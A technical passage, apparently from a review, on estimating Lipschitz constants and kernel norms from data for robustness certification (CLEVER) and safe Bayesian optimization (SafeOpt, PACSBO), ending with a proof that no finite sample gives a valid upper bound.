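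Let g be the score of the chosen class minus the score of a rival class. The classifier cannot switch to the rival as long as g stays positive. If g(x₀) is the margin at the original image and L is the Lipschitz constant of g nearby, no change to the image smaller than g(x₀)/L can bring g to zero. The same rule certified a safe radius for the test function.

Anyone with the weights can compute the slope of g exactly at a single image, but finding the steepest slope in a ball around that image is hard because an ImageNet photograph has 150,528 input values in the networks Weng and colleagues tested. Multiplying the layers' stretching factors gives an upper bound on this slope, but often a very loose one, so CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) estimates it instead. For each image and rival class, Weng and colleagues drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points within a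 radius of 5, computed the gradient norm (the local steepness) at each point, and fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 batch maxima. The score is the margin divided by the fitted location, capped at 5. On one graphics card, a batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet and 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3, so a full run for Inception-v3 would take about 74 minutes per image and rival class. They found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough for a reasonably stable score.

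They checked the CLEVER scores against two strong attacks. An attack that succeeds with a change of a given size proves that the true safe radius is no larger, so a score above that size must be too high. For MobileNet and ResNet-50, at most 4% of the 100 ImageNet images had such a score in any comparison. For Inception-v3, with change measured by ordinary Euclidean distance, the stronger attack showed that the score was too high for 25%, 23% or 15% of images, depending on the rival class, though the excess was fairly small. The attacks could not confirm the remaining scores, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller change.

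The CLEVER experiments on the smaller networks also included the Wood and Zhang method, which uses slopes between pairs of points. For a seven-layer network trained on small colour images and a randomly chosen rival class, the attack succeeded with an average change of 0.372. The average CLEVER score was 0.146, while pair slopes gave an average of 2.497, nearly seven times the change the attack needed. Slopes between random points in high dimensions are far below the Lipschitz constant, and the extreme-value fit could not correct the underestimate. CLEVER avoids the problem by measuring the gradient, which covers all directions at once, but that requires access to the network's weights.

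The theorem's conditions also fit neural networks imperfectly. Weng and colleagues proved that the gradient norm of a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through) takes only finitely many values. Each unit divides the input space in two, and the gradient is constant within each resulting region. With three units and two inputs, there are at most seven regions. Once the batches are large enough, nearly every batch contains a point from the steepest region, so nearly all the maxima are exactly equal. No reverse Weibull limit exists in that case, so for such networks the fitted distribution can only be an approximation at moderate batch sizes.

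### The objection about hidden gradients

Goodfellow (2018) objected within months, in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Security guarantees require a lower bound on the size of a harmful change.

Goodfellow's counterexample applies a staircase function to the inputs of an ordinary, fragile network, rounding each value up to the nearest of 255 levels. The rounding hardly alters the images, so the network remains about as fragile as before. But a staircase is flat almost everywhere, so randomly sampled gradients are all zero, and the network's CLEVER score is extremely high. CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz continuous functions, and a staircase is not one, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp of width δ, which makes the function Lipschitz continuous. As δ shrinks, the chance that any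 finite sample includes a point on a ramp becomes arbitrarily small. (With many inputs the ramps must be extremely narrow, because one input on a ramp is enough to produce a nonzero gradient, but they can be made as narrow as needed.) As with the spike in the test function, nearly all of the function's change happens in places that random points almost never reach.

Goodfellow added that the problem can arise by accident. Some networks contain units whose output levels off, and a computer may round their tiny gradients to zero. The user then gets a good score and cannot tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

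Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that they intended the score for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can use backward pass differentiable approximation, which applies a gradient-hiding step such as rounding when computing the network's output but treats it as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. The paper's test of this technique used a 121-layer network, 100 ImageNet images and two kinds of preprocessing that hide gradients. For the easiest rival class, the average score was 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.102 with colours reduced from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 with JPEG compression. If the gradients had still been hidden, preprocessing would have raised the scores.

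They also derived a second version of the score, which uses the gradient at the original image and the largest curvature nearby. They estimated this curvature, which is again a maximum over a ball, with the same kind of fit. On a seven-layer network with random rival classes, the new score averaged 0.036 and the original 0.049, while the attack needed 0.264.

The reply resolves the staircase example only if the designer knows which component hides the gradient, and Goodfellow had already acknowledged that a user who knows the cause can remove it. The reply does not help when training happens to produce a narrow steep region, because there is no separate component to skip. In either version, the fitted location is still an estimate.

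The exchange took place when exact verification was very slow. Weng and colleagues mention that checking one input on a network of a few hundred units could take hours. Robustness claims today usually rest on limits that a sampled score does not provide, either upper limits on the safe radius from attacks adapted to the particular defence or proven lower limits that verification programs compute from the weights.

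### What a goodness-of-fit test can detect

People who use this method often support it with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which rejects the fit if the cumulative distribution of the recorded maxima is too far from that of the fitted curve at any point. In the CLEVER experiments, between 93% and 100% of the fits passed at the 5% level for every network, and Weng and colleagues took this as evidence that the fitted location is a good estimate of the constant.

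Inception-v3 is a useful check on that inference, because attacks refuted up to a quarter of its scores even though all of its fits passed in every setting.

A fitted curve can pass the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and still put the ceiling in the wrong place. Take two reverse Weibull distributions with the same mean and standard deviation, one with shape 5 and the other with shape 10. The first has its ceiling 4.4 standard deviations above the mean and the second 8.3, but their cumulative curves never differ by more than about 0.025. With 500 maxima, the test rejects at the 5% level only when the gap exceeds about 0.06, so it will usually accept either curve. The test is also too lenient when the curve is fitted to the same maxima, because its standard thresholds assume a curve chosen in advance.

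The test cannot detect features in places that the sample missed. If all 1,000 points miss the spike, the maxima have the same distribution as they would without it, so the test gives the same result. A rejection is still informative, because it means the assumed form does not fit even the observed data.

### Fitting the density of all the slopes

Chakrabarty and colleagues also rely on the fact that the distribution of slopes ends at L, but they use every slope and do not assume a particular family of distributions. They apply kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump, called a kernel, on each observed slope and adds the bumps to form a density curve. (These kernels have nothing to do with the kernel norm.) Their estimate is the largest slope at which the curve's height is at least a small chosen cutoff β.

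They tested the method on five functions of one variable with known constants, using 100 or 500 data points, cutoffs of 0.01 and 0.0001, and 100 runs for each combination. Every reported estimate was above the true constant. The average overshoot ranged from about 0.5% to 15% and was smaller with more data and larger with a lower cutoff. For x − x³/3 on the interval from −1 to 1, where L is 1, the average estimate with a cutoff of 0.01 was 1.018 from 100 points and 1.005 from 500. One of the five functions was designed to make estimates that multiply the largest observed slope fail. Its constant is 8.378, and the average estimates were between 8.5 and 9.4.

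Overestimating the constant is safe for their purpose. They use it to design a first controller for a partly unknown system, and they prove that a controller designed for too large a constant also works for the true one. This guarantee fails if the constant is too small.

The estimate overshoots because of the smoothing. The bumps on the steepest observed slopes extend past the largest one by a distance that depends on their width, and the cutoff determines how much of that excess counts. On smooth functions with plenty of data, the largest observed slope is only slightly too low, and the excess is enough to cover the difference. If the data miss the spike, the density curve and the estimate both end a little above 0.628. The theorem concerns the steepest sampled slope and does not show that the smoothed estimate exceeds L.

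### Recent uses in control and safe exploration

Control engineers still rely on these estimates to prove safety and stability, and some of their papers state the assumptions this adds to their proofs more openly than others.

*Spatiotemporal Tubes based Control of Unknown Multi-Agent Systems for Temporal Reach-Avoid-Stay Tasks* fits a reverse Weibull distribution to slopes sampled along the boundaries of tubes, the moving regions within which a controller must keep each agent. The designers compute these boundaries themselves, so they can sample them as densely as they like without risk. The paper recommends a very small α and very large samples, which give a precise approximation but no certificate.

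The problem is harder when the constant belongs to the unknown system. Zaker, Angeli and Lavaei (2025), in *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks*, certify from noisy data that all trajectories of a network converge towards one another, and demonstrate the method on 10,000 connected oscillators. They check a stability condition at sampled points and require μ + 𝓛ε ≤ 0, where μ is the worst value of the condition at the samples, ε is the largest distance from any point to the nearest sample, and 𝓛 is a constant that depends on the steepness of the unknown dynamics. If μ is −0.02 and ε is 0.01, for example, the check passes for any 𝓛 up to 2. An estimate of 1.5 would pass even if the true value were 3, and the certificate would be invalid.

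Zaker and colleagues give a guarantee with confidence 1 "when the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is given". For unknown systems they estimate the constant from data, with a reverse Weibull fit and a goodness-of-fit test, and the full confidence no longer applies. They also treat the noisy measurements as a Lipschitz function of the input. That holds only if the measurement error varies smoothly with the input, since independent errors could make two nearly identical inputs produce quite different readings. In their systems, scaling the state scales the response by the same factor, so samples from the unit sphere represent the whole space, though they could still miss a narrow steep region on the sphere.

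*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes a known Lipschitz constant, which need not be tight. It justifies the assumption by citing the many published estimation methods, including Wood and Zhang's, as "making this a reasonable assumption in a data-driven context". The guarantees are deterministic if the constant is correct, but an estimate from the cited methods may be too low, so it cannot support a deterministic guarantee.

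*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) has a similar gap. A barrier function is positive inside a safe region, and a controller that keeps it from turning negative keeps the system inside. The algorithm begins by estimating the Lipschitz constants of the barrier function and of the controlled system. For the system's constant, the paper suggests sampling many pairs and computing what it calls a lower bound, and it leaves the study of estimation methods to others. The final confidence level accounts for the randomness of the samples that cover the region, but not for the chance that an estimated constant is too low.

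In safe exploration, underestimating the Lipschitz constant can lead to accidents during learning as well as afterwards. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes a method that keeps a set of possible next states for each combination of state and action. The method uses the Lipschitz constant and data from the region known to be safe to rule out some of these next states. As the sets shrink, the region that the agent may enter grows. The safety guarantee requires each set to contain the true next state. If the constant is too low, the method can rule out the true next state, and the agent may then enter a state from which it cannot avoid an accident.

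Yang and colleagues prove that such a region cannot expand without some assumption about continuity. In their experiments on standard control tasks, the agent broke no constraint. They treat the estimated constant as critical prior knowledge and describe the Wood and Zhang steps for obtaining it from an offline dataset, recorded before exploration begins. The estimate can reflect only the states that the dataset covers. If the data came from cautious operation, the steepest places are likely to be missing, because a cautious operator avoids states where safety changes abruptly.

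## Estimating a kernel norm from data

The kernel norm sets the width of SafeOpt's error band, so underestimating it makes the band too narrow at every untried input.

### The error band

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A kernel sets the correlation between the values at two inputs. Gaussian-process regression starts from such a distribution, usually centred on zero, and updates it with measurements. Let y be the list of readings so far, K the table of kernel scores between every two tried inputs, k(x) the list of scores between a new input x and the tried ones, and λ the assumed variance of the noise. The updated prediction and variance at x are

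μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y and σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x),

where I is the identity matrix. After one exact measurement y₀ at x₀, with a kernel that equals 1 at distance zero, these reduce to k(x, x₀) · y₀ and 1 − k(x, x₀)². Near x₀ the prediction is close to y₀ and the standard deviation close to 0. Far from x₀ the prediction returns to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

SafeOpt, by Sui and colleagues, puts a band of width βσ(x) on each side of the prediction. As Fiedler and colleagues restate it, SafeOpt enlarges the safe set in each round much as LoSBO does, but starts from the worst value the band allows at each safe input instead of from a reading and its largest possible error. It then tries the input with the widest band among the safe inputs that could be the best setting or could enlarge the safe set.

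The guarantee requires the target function to stay inside the band at every input and in every round, with probability at least 1 − δ. For an assumed noise variance of at most 1, a factor that achieves this is

β = ‖f‖ + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)),

where R limits the size of the noise. Anyone who knows R can compute the second term from the list of tried inputs. The first term is the kernel norm of the unknown function, and in practice users have to replace it with an assumed bound B.

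The prediction depends on the readings y but the variance does not, so a surprising measurement moves the centre of the band without widening it. Only the norm bound B reflects how irregular the target function may be. If B is too small, the band may not contain the function, and any safety guarantee based on the band may fail.

The test function shows the size of the effect. Take the exponential kernel exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), the roughest member of the Matérn family. Its space contains functions with corners, so the triangular spike has a finite norm. On the interval from 0 to 1, the norm has an explicit formula:

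‖f‖² = ½ [ f(0)² + f(1)² + (1/ℓ) ∫ f(x)² dx + ℓ ∫ f′(x)² dx ].

With ℓ = 0.1, the norm of the test function is 0.524. The spike adds 50,000 to the integral of the squared slope and raises the norm to about 50.

Suppose we measure the hazard exactly at eleven points, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, but with 0.71 in place of 0.7. At x = 0.7, the prediction is 0.101 and the standard deviation is 0.42. Because the measurements are exact, the factor multiplying the standard deviation is the norm alone, so B = 0.524 gives an upper limit of 0.101 + 0.524 × 0.42, or about 0.32. This limit certifies x = 0.7 as safe, which is correct for the test function but wrong if the spike is there, since the hazard is then 0.605. With B = 50, the upper limit is about 21, so the same data can't certify x = 0.7 as safe.

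### What a wrong factor does

Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a valid factor β, and published ones fixed it at 2, 3 or 4. To see how often a band with β = 2 fails, they generated 100 functions with kernel norm 10 on the interval from −2 to 2. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings, with inputs from 0 to 1, and checked whether the function stayed inside the band over the whole interval. On average, a function left the band in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, larger than the mean, so the heuristic worked for some functions and failed most of the time for others.

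They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function with norm 10, with a safety threshold slightly below the function's average value. Fixing β at 2 led 2,862 runs to try at least one unsafe input. No run tried one with the valid formula, the true norm and δ = 0.01. With the same formula but an assumed norm of 2.5, 1,338 runs tried one, although δ = 0.01 allows only about 100 in 10,000.

Their summary table lists these same percentages as the worst results among 100 functions, next to the averages:

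| Setting | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| Assumed norm 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| True norm 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| Assumed norm 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |
| LoSBO, with no norm | 0% | 0% | 0.02% |

With an assumed norm of 2.5, the average violation rate is below the permitted 1%. An engineer who tested that setting on many functions and looked only at the average would approve it, even though about one run in seven on the worst function has a violation. The last column shows how often SafeOpt could not start. This happened in two runs out of three when the assumed norm was only twice the true norm, and in almost a third of runs even with the true norm.

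### Why ordinary knowledge does not give a norm

Fiedler and colleagues surveyed the known ways to express the kernel norm and saw no way to derive B from what engineers know, except in trivial cases. They therefore turned to the Lipschitz constant.

Some expressions define the norm as a limit over finite sets of points, but any one set gives only a lower estimate, and computing it requires exact function values. For continuous kernels on a bounded region, the squared norm is also a weighted sum of squared coefficients, one for each of infinitely many basis functions, with heavier weights on the more rapidly varying ones. For kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, it is a weighted integral over the function's frequencies, with heavier weights on higher frequencies. These two formulas show what the norm penalizes, but to get a number from them, an engineer would need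 limits on all the coefficients or on the whole frequency spectrum. Knowing that a car's deviation changes by at most 40 centimetres per tenth of a parameter's range does not provide such limits.

The exponential kernel on an interval is an easy exception, and it shows where the difficulty starts. If the target function never exceeds M in size and its slope never exceeds L, the formula above gives

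‖f‖² ≤ ½ [ 2M² + M²/ℓ + ℓL² ].

For the test function, M = 0.3 and L = 0.628 give an upper bound of 0.75 on the kernel norm, whose true value is 0.524. But this bound requires knowing L, and someone who knows L can certify settings directly with the LoSBO rule. The next smoother Matérn kernel would also require a limit on the second derivative, and engineers usually know less about the second derivative than about the slope.

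The problem is worse with the squared-exponential kernel. Every function in its space extends to the whole number line and fades towards zero far from the interval, and the function's values on the interval determine that extension. Without its spike, the test function extends to a sine wave that repeats forever, so even then it has no finite squared-exponential norm at any length scale. (On a finite grid of settings every function has a finite norm, but this one's norm grows without limit as the grid gets finer.) Even if an engineer knew that the hazard was perfectly smooth, stayed between 0.1 and 0.3 and never had a slope above 0.628, there would still be no valid B.

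### The smallest function that fits the data

Measurements give a lower bound on the kernel norm, just as they do on the Lipschitz constant. Of the many functions that pass through a set of exact measurements, exactly one has the smallest norm. This minimum-norm interpolant, s, is a sum of kernel functions centred on the measured inputs, with weights K⁻¹y. Its squared norm is yᵀK⁻¹y, which can be computed from the data. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) starts from the fact that the norm of s never exceeds that of the target function.

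The proof uses the defining property of an RKHS, which is that the inner product of a function g with the bump centred on x equals g(x). The difference f − s is zero at every measured input, because both functions pass through the data. Its inner product with every bump in s is therefore zero, so f − s is orthogonal to s. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖²,

and so ‖s‖ ≤ ‖f‖. The same argument applies to any other function that passes through the data, which proves that s has the smallest norm of them all. For instance, the two-bump function that takes the values +1 and −1 at points 0.01 apart is an interpolant of this kind. Since its norm is 20, every function that makes that change over that distance has a norm of at least 20.

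With the exponential kernel and the eleven evenly spaced points, the interpolant of the test function has norm 0.506, about 3.5% below the true 0.524. If the function includes the spike and the point at 0.7 is moved to 0.71, the interpolant's norm is still 0.506, but the true norm is 50. A point exactly on the peak raises the interpolant's norm only to 0.79, which is more than 60 times too low, because the neighbouring measurements are 0.1 away and a broad bump fits them as well as a narrow spike does.

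An interpolant of noisy readings can have a larger norm than the target function, so its norm is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. If no error exceeds E, the smallest norm among all functions that pass within E of every reading is a lower bound, because the target function is one of them.

It is tempting to use the interpolant's norm as B when the data look plentiful. Wenzel and colleagues give a sharper form of the error band for exact data that shows why this fails:

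|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ σ(x) · √(‖f‖² − ‖s‖²).

The uncertainty depends on the part of ‖f‖ that the interpolant s does not capture. Setting ‖f‖ equal to ‖s‖ gives an error band of width zero, which amounts to claiming that s equals f everywhere.

### Cross-validation and marginal likelihood

People who use Gaussian processes for prediction choose the model's settings by how well it fits on average. Cross-validation fits the model to part of the data and keeps the settings with the smallest average error on the rest. Marginal likelihood scores each choice of settings by the probability density the Gaussian process gives to all the readings together. Both can produce an estimate of the norm, directly or indirectly, but neither gives an upper bound on it.

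Marginal likelihood usually sets the kernel's amplitude. Multiplying a kernel by a² multiplies the standard deviation by a and divides every function's norm by a. A band with β = 2 and amplitude a is therefore the same as a band with the original kernel and an assumed norm of 2a. For n exact readings, the amplitude with the highest marginal likelihood is

a = ‖s‖/√n,

so this recipe assumes a norm of 2‖s‖/√n. With the eleven readings of the test function, that is 2 × 0.506/3.32, or about 0.31. The data have already proved that the norm is at least 0.506. With any more than four readings, the recipe assumes a norm that its own data rule out. The band may still contain the target function, because the theorem allows for the worst function with a given norm and most functions are milder, but the theorem no longer applies.

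The formula divides by √n because marginal likelihood models the target function as a random draw from the Gaussian process. For such a draw, the interpolant's norm grows like √n as readings accumulate, so dividing by √n keeps the fitted amplitude stable. If the function instead has a finite norm, its interpolants' norms level off, and the fitted amplitude shrinks towards zero as more data arrive.

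Cross-validation chooses a norm more directly when it sets the penalty in kernel ridge regression, which looks for the function g that minimizes

(y₁ − g(x₁))² + … + (yₙ − g(xₙ))² + λ‖g‖².

The interpolant s has no misfit, so its total is λ‖s‖². The minimizer's total cannot be higher, which bounds its norm by ‖s‖. Every penalty that cross-validation could pick therefore gives a fitted function whose norm is no larger than the lower estimate. One could also cross-validate a cap B on the norm, fitting the data as closely as possible subject to ‖g‖ ≤ B. With exact data, every cap above ‖s‖ allows the interpolant, which fits perfectly. If the method breaks ties in favour of the smallest norm, raising the cap further changes no prediction, so the held-out errors are the same for all of these caps.

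Average error is also the wrong measure for a rare hazard. A model that matches the test function perfectly but misses the spike has a mean squared error of 0.0000017 over the interval, which is a root mean squared error of 0.0013. Noise in an ordinary sensor would hide an error of that size, yet the model is wrong by 0.5 at the one place where the hazard exceeds its limit.

Both methods also choose length scales, and a poor choice can invalidate the band even when B was right for the original kernel. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a function can belong to the space of a squared-exponential kernel with one length scale but not to the space of the same kernel with another. They add that users often adapt such settings during optimization and that guarantees for this practice are only slowly emerging. In one of their tests with Matérn kernels, the regression used four times the true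 length scale, and they report violations in 12.57% of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. An average cannot exceed the worst case, so one of these figures must be wrong, but both are far above the permitted 1%.

### Extrapolating the growing norm

The interpolant's norm rises as data accumulate and, for a function in the kernel's space, approaches the true norm from below. Wenzel and colleagues estimate this limit using a theorem about how fast the norm rises for kernels of finite smoothness, such as the Matérn family. An earlier heuristic assumed without proof that the rise is exponential.

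Let h be the fill distance, the largest distance from any point of the domain to the nearest measurement. If the target function f is somewhat smoother than it must be to belong to the kernel's space, and the measurement points are spread evenly, then ‖f − s‖ is at most a constant times a power of h. The exponent depends on how much smoother f is, but the user does not need to know the exponent in advance.

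Their first algorithm estimates the norm itself. By Pythagoras' theorem, ‖s‖² is smaller than ‖f‖² by ‖f − s‖², so the interpolants' squared norms should follow c − c′h^β. The algorithm computes the interpolant on increasingly fine grids, fits c, c′ and β by least squares, and returns √c as the estimate of ‖f‖.

The second algorithm is meant to give an upper bound. It uses nested grids, where each grid contains all the points of the one before. The squared norm of the target function is then the squared norm of the first interpolant plus the squared norms of all later changes from one interpolant to the next. The algorithm fits a power of h to the changes computed so far, extrapolates to infinitely many grids, and sums the resulting geometric series.

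For the test function, with the exponential kernel and ℓ = 0.1, the interpolants on grids of 9, 17 and 33 points have norms of 0.497, 0.517 and 0.522. Fitting the curve of the first algorithm through the three squared norms gives an estimate of 0.525, close to the true norm of 0.524.

Wenzel and colleagues tested both algorithms on nine functions, six of one variable and three of two, with three Matérn kernels. For sin(2πx) on the interval from −1 to 1 and the kernel they call Matérn 1, the true norm is 21.192. The first algorithm returned 21.190 and the second 21.288, about half a percent too high. With the roughest kernel, Matérn 0, the second algorithm returned 4.49873 for the same function, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880. This result, from their own table, contradicts their conclusion that the second algorithm always gave an upper bound where they knew the true norm. The shortfall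 is less than 0.002% and would rarely matter in practice, but it shows that the algorithm gives an estimate and not a certified upper bound. The derivation requires a constant that is large enough for every grid, and the algorithm replaces it with a least-squares fit, which passes through the middle of the observed changes.

Their convergence theorem is exact, but they call the algorithms "to some extent heuristic" because they apply the theorem to finitely many points. They compare this to using the central limit theorem on a finite sample. The theorem gives the eventual rate of convergence, but not how fine the grid must be before that rate appears.

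With the spike, that point lies far beyond the grids used here. If the spacing is halved repeatedly from 1/8, as in the grids of 9, 17 and 33 points above, no grid point falls on the spike until the grid has 65,537 points. The largest one-dimensional grid in the tests had 513. Up to that size, all the interpolants would have the same norms as without the spike, and the extrapolation would return about 0.524 for a function whose norm is 50. Wenzel and colleagues say that a function outside the kernel's space is easy to detect, because the norms of its interpolants grow without limit. That holds once the grid is fine enough to sample whatever puts the function outside the space. If a smooth curve had a corner on a tiny, unsampled bump, the norms would level off just as they would without the bump.

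They also demonstrate the first algorithm on a controller for a chemical reactor, a continuously stirred tank. Model predictive control chooses each action by solving an optimization problem at every time step, which can take too long for real-time use. A fast approximation keeps the original guarantees if its error stays below a limit that the designer chose, 0.0051 here. Proving that the error stays below this limit with a kernel interpolant requires the norm of the map from reactor states to actions, which the algorithm estimated at 45.96. To check the estimate, they fitted an interpolant to 50 random points and compared the resulting error band with the true map on a 100 by 100 grid. The map stayed inside the band at every grid point.

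This result supports using the estimate for that controller, but it does not show that the true norm is at most 45.96. A band can contain a function even when B is too low, as the average results with a fixed factor of 2 showed. The test also used the algorithm that estimates the norm, not the one designed to give an upper bound, and the estimating algorithm slightly underestimated the norm of sin(2πx) with two of the three kernels.

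The reactor example also satisfies conditions that most safety problems do not. Its target function is a computer program, so anyone can evaluate it exactly and safely at any state. Wenzel and colleagues assume such access throughout and leave noisy or restricted measurements to future work. Their method also needs a dense grid over the whole domain, which they say limits it to a few dimensions. They used up to 6,561 points (81 × 81) in two dimensions. The same density in five dimensions would take about 3.5 billion points, whereas Menn and colleagues had 15 laps of driving for one of their experiments.

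### Norms of simulated functions

Instead of extrapolating, one can simulate many functions that agree with the measurements, compute their norms, and choose a B larger than most of them.

Tokmak and colleagues build each simulated function as a sum of kernel bumps, at least 500 when the domain is the unit interval. The first few bumps sit on the inputs already tried, and their weights make the function match the measurements up to noise. The other bumps have random centres and random weights between −1 and 1. Because the sum is finite, the double-sum formula gives the function's norm. A neural network also estimates the norm from the measurements. Its estimate can only raise the result, and the guarantee does not depend on it.

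With exact readings, Pythagoras' theorem again applies, so the squared norm of a simulated function is the sum of ‖s‖² (the squared lower estimate) and the squared norm of whatever the random bumps add between the measurements. With few measurements, the second term is close to the squared norm of the random bumps alone. For 500 weights spread evenly between −1 and 1, the norm of the bumps is typically √(500/3), or about 13, whatever the target function is. The part of B that exceeds the lower estimate therefore comes from the simulator's settings. Doubling the range of the weights doubles the norm of what the bumps add, and more measurements shrink it because they leave the bumps less room to vary.

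The idea first appeared in *PACSBO* (probably approximately correct safe Bayesian optimization), by Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), but with a different guarantee. PACSBO sets B to at least the average norm of the simulated functions plus a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. The margin shrinks as the number of simulated functions grows. In a toy example with 100 bumps and a true norm of 1, B had to be at least 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

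The PACSBO guarantee assumes that the average norm over infinitely many simulated functions is at least the norm of the target function, which is most of what the theorem is meant to establish. Simulating more functions gives a more accurate average, but it cannot show that the average is above the true norm. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that one can design functions for which the assumption fails, especially functions with a very large norm when measurements are few and the range of the weights is small. They respond that they choose a wide range, and that even if the assumption fails, their estimate is still informed by data, whereas SafeOpt's users guess the norm.

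The 2025 method replaces the average with a ranking, which gives a tighter B. It simulates m functions, sorts their norms, discards a permitted number of the largest and returns the largest of the rest. The theorem takes two error levels, γ and κ, and requires

(1 − γ)^(m−1) · (1 + γ(m − 1)) ≤ κ.

It concludes that, with confidence at least 1 − κ, B is at least ‖f‖ with probability at least 1 − γ.

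The left side of the condition is the probability that at most one of m independent draws lands in the top fraction γ of their distribution. For γ = 0.1 and m = 64, it is 0.9⁶³ × 7.3, or about 0.0096, just below κ = 0.01. With 63 functions it is 0.0105, which is too high. So with 99% confidence, at least two of 64 simulated norms land in the top tenth, which puts the second largest above at least 90% of the distribution. The paper's experiments used 1,000 functions, enough for the method to discard nearly 80 of the largest norms.

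The condition contains only m, γ and κ, so 64 simulated functions satisfy it whether the target function is a steering margin, a reactor or a function with the spike. The theorem's Assumption 2 links the simulated functions to the target function. It requires that, given the measurements so far, the norms of the target and simulated functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Under that assumption, a new norm exceeds the top-tenth mark one time in ten, and the result follows. Without it, the 64 norms give information only about the simulator.

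The spike violates the assumption badly. The experiments used a Matérn kernel whose functions have no corners, so the spike has a finite norm only after its corners are rounded. With that kernel at ℓ = 0.1, any rounded spike of the same height and width has a norm above 500,000. The random bumps have at most 500 weights between −1 and 1, so they contribute a norm of at most 500, and usually about 13. If the measurements miss the spike, every simulated function will be far too smooth. With a million simulated functions instead of 64, B would summarize their distribution more precisely, but the distribution would still be wrong.

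Tokmak and colleagues accept that the target function is fixed and that nobody can sample from the process that produced it, so their assumption amounts to having a "sampling oracle". They write that simulating functions imposes a prior on the target function and puts the method essentially in the Bayesian setting, in which probabilities describe beliefs about the function as well as noise. They defend the assumption by arguing that every method in this family restricts the target function somehow. SafeOpt requires a norm of at most B, chosen in advance and never revised. Their assumption requires the function to be a sum of bumps like the simulated ones, but it allows norms of up to 500 and gives tighter bounds as data arrive. They also argue that it is easier to interpret than the PACSBO assumption about averages, because it directly links the target function to the simulated ones.

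They are right that some restriction is unavoidable, and a B that responds to data should often be better than a guess. But SafeOpt's assumption concerns only one number, and a worried user can make it safer by raising B. Assumption 2 concerns a whole distribution, so there is no equally simple way to make it cautious, although a wider range of weights pushes B up. It would be easier to defend if the other norms came from past tasks of the same kind as the new one instead of from a random-number generator.

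The experiments mostly test the method where the assumption nearly holds. Tokmak and colleagues generated 200 functions from 100 to 1,000 bumps each, with norms between 1 and 10, and estimated each norm from inputs spread uniformly over the domain. B was too low for two of the 200, well within the permitted 10%. These functions were generated in almost the same way as the simulated ones, and no inputs were excluded for safety. In less artificial tests, the method tuned controllers in six simulated environments, including a lunar lander, and balanced a real pendulum for 30 iterations, all without a safety violation. In the simulations, SafeOpt often violated the limits when its assumed norm was small, and mostly explored very little or stopped early when it was large. These runs are evidence that the simulated norms are sensible for such systems, but a B that was too low could also have produced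 no violations.

The guarantee also weakens over a long run. The algorithm keeps the smallest B found so far, so a single B that is too low persists for the rest of the run. The theorem covers one iteration fixed in advance, and a corollary extends it to all iterations at once with the same γ. The corollary's proof applies the theorem at the first iteration where B is too low, but the data determine which iteration that is, so the theorem does not cover it. The standard correction adds up the error probabilities of all the iterations. At γ = 0.1, the total reaches 1 after ten iterations, which leaves no guarantee.

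## Why no finite data set gives an upper bound

Each estimator described so far fails on the spike in a different way, and no cleverer estimator can succeed. If a procedure uses only measurements and guarantees an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of every possible function, it must return infinity almost every time.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a procedure measures an unknown function f on the interval from 0 to 1 at n inputs, with or without noise, and returns a number U, which may be infinite. Each reading depends on f only through the value of f at that input. The procedure is valid at level 1 − α if

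P(U ≥ L(f)) ≥ 1 − α for every Lipschitz function f,

where L(f) is the Lipschitz constant of f. The theorem states that for any valid procedure,

P(U = ∞) ≥ 1 − α for every Lipschitz function f.

At the 95% level, the procedure returns infinity at least 95% of the time, even if f is constant.

The proof is simplest when the inputs are uniformly random. Let f be any function with Lipschitz constant L(f), and let M be any number. Let f₊ be the sum of f and a triangular bump of height 0.5 and half-width w. The bump rises 0.5 over a distance w, while f changes by at most L(f) · w over the same distance, so the Lipschitz constant of f₊ is at least 0.5/w − L(f). This exceeds M when w is small enough.

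If the procedure runs on f and on f₊ with the same random inputs and the same noise, the two runs produce the same readings and the same U unless an input lands on the bump. The bump covers a strip of width 2w, so the chance that any of the n inputs lands on it is at most 2wn. Since the procedure is valid for f₊, it returns at least M on f₊ with probability at least 1 − α. It must therefore return at least M on f with probability at least 1 − α − 2wn. Shrinking w keeps the constant of f₊ above M and drives 2wn to zero, so this probability is at least 1 − α. This holds for every M, so U is infinite on f with probability at least 1 − α.

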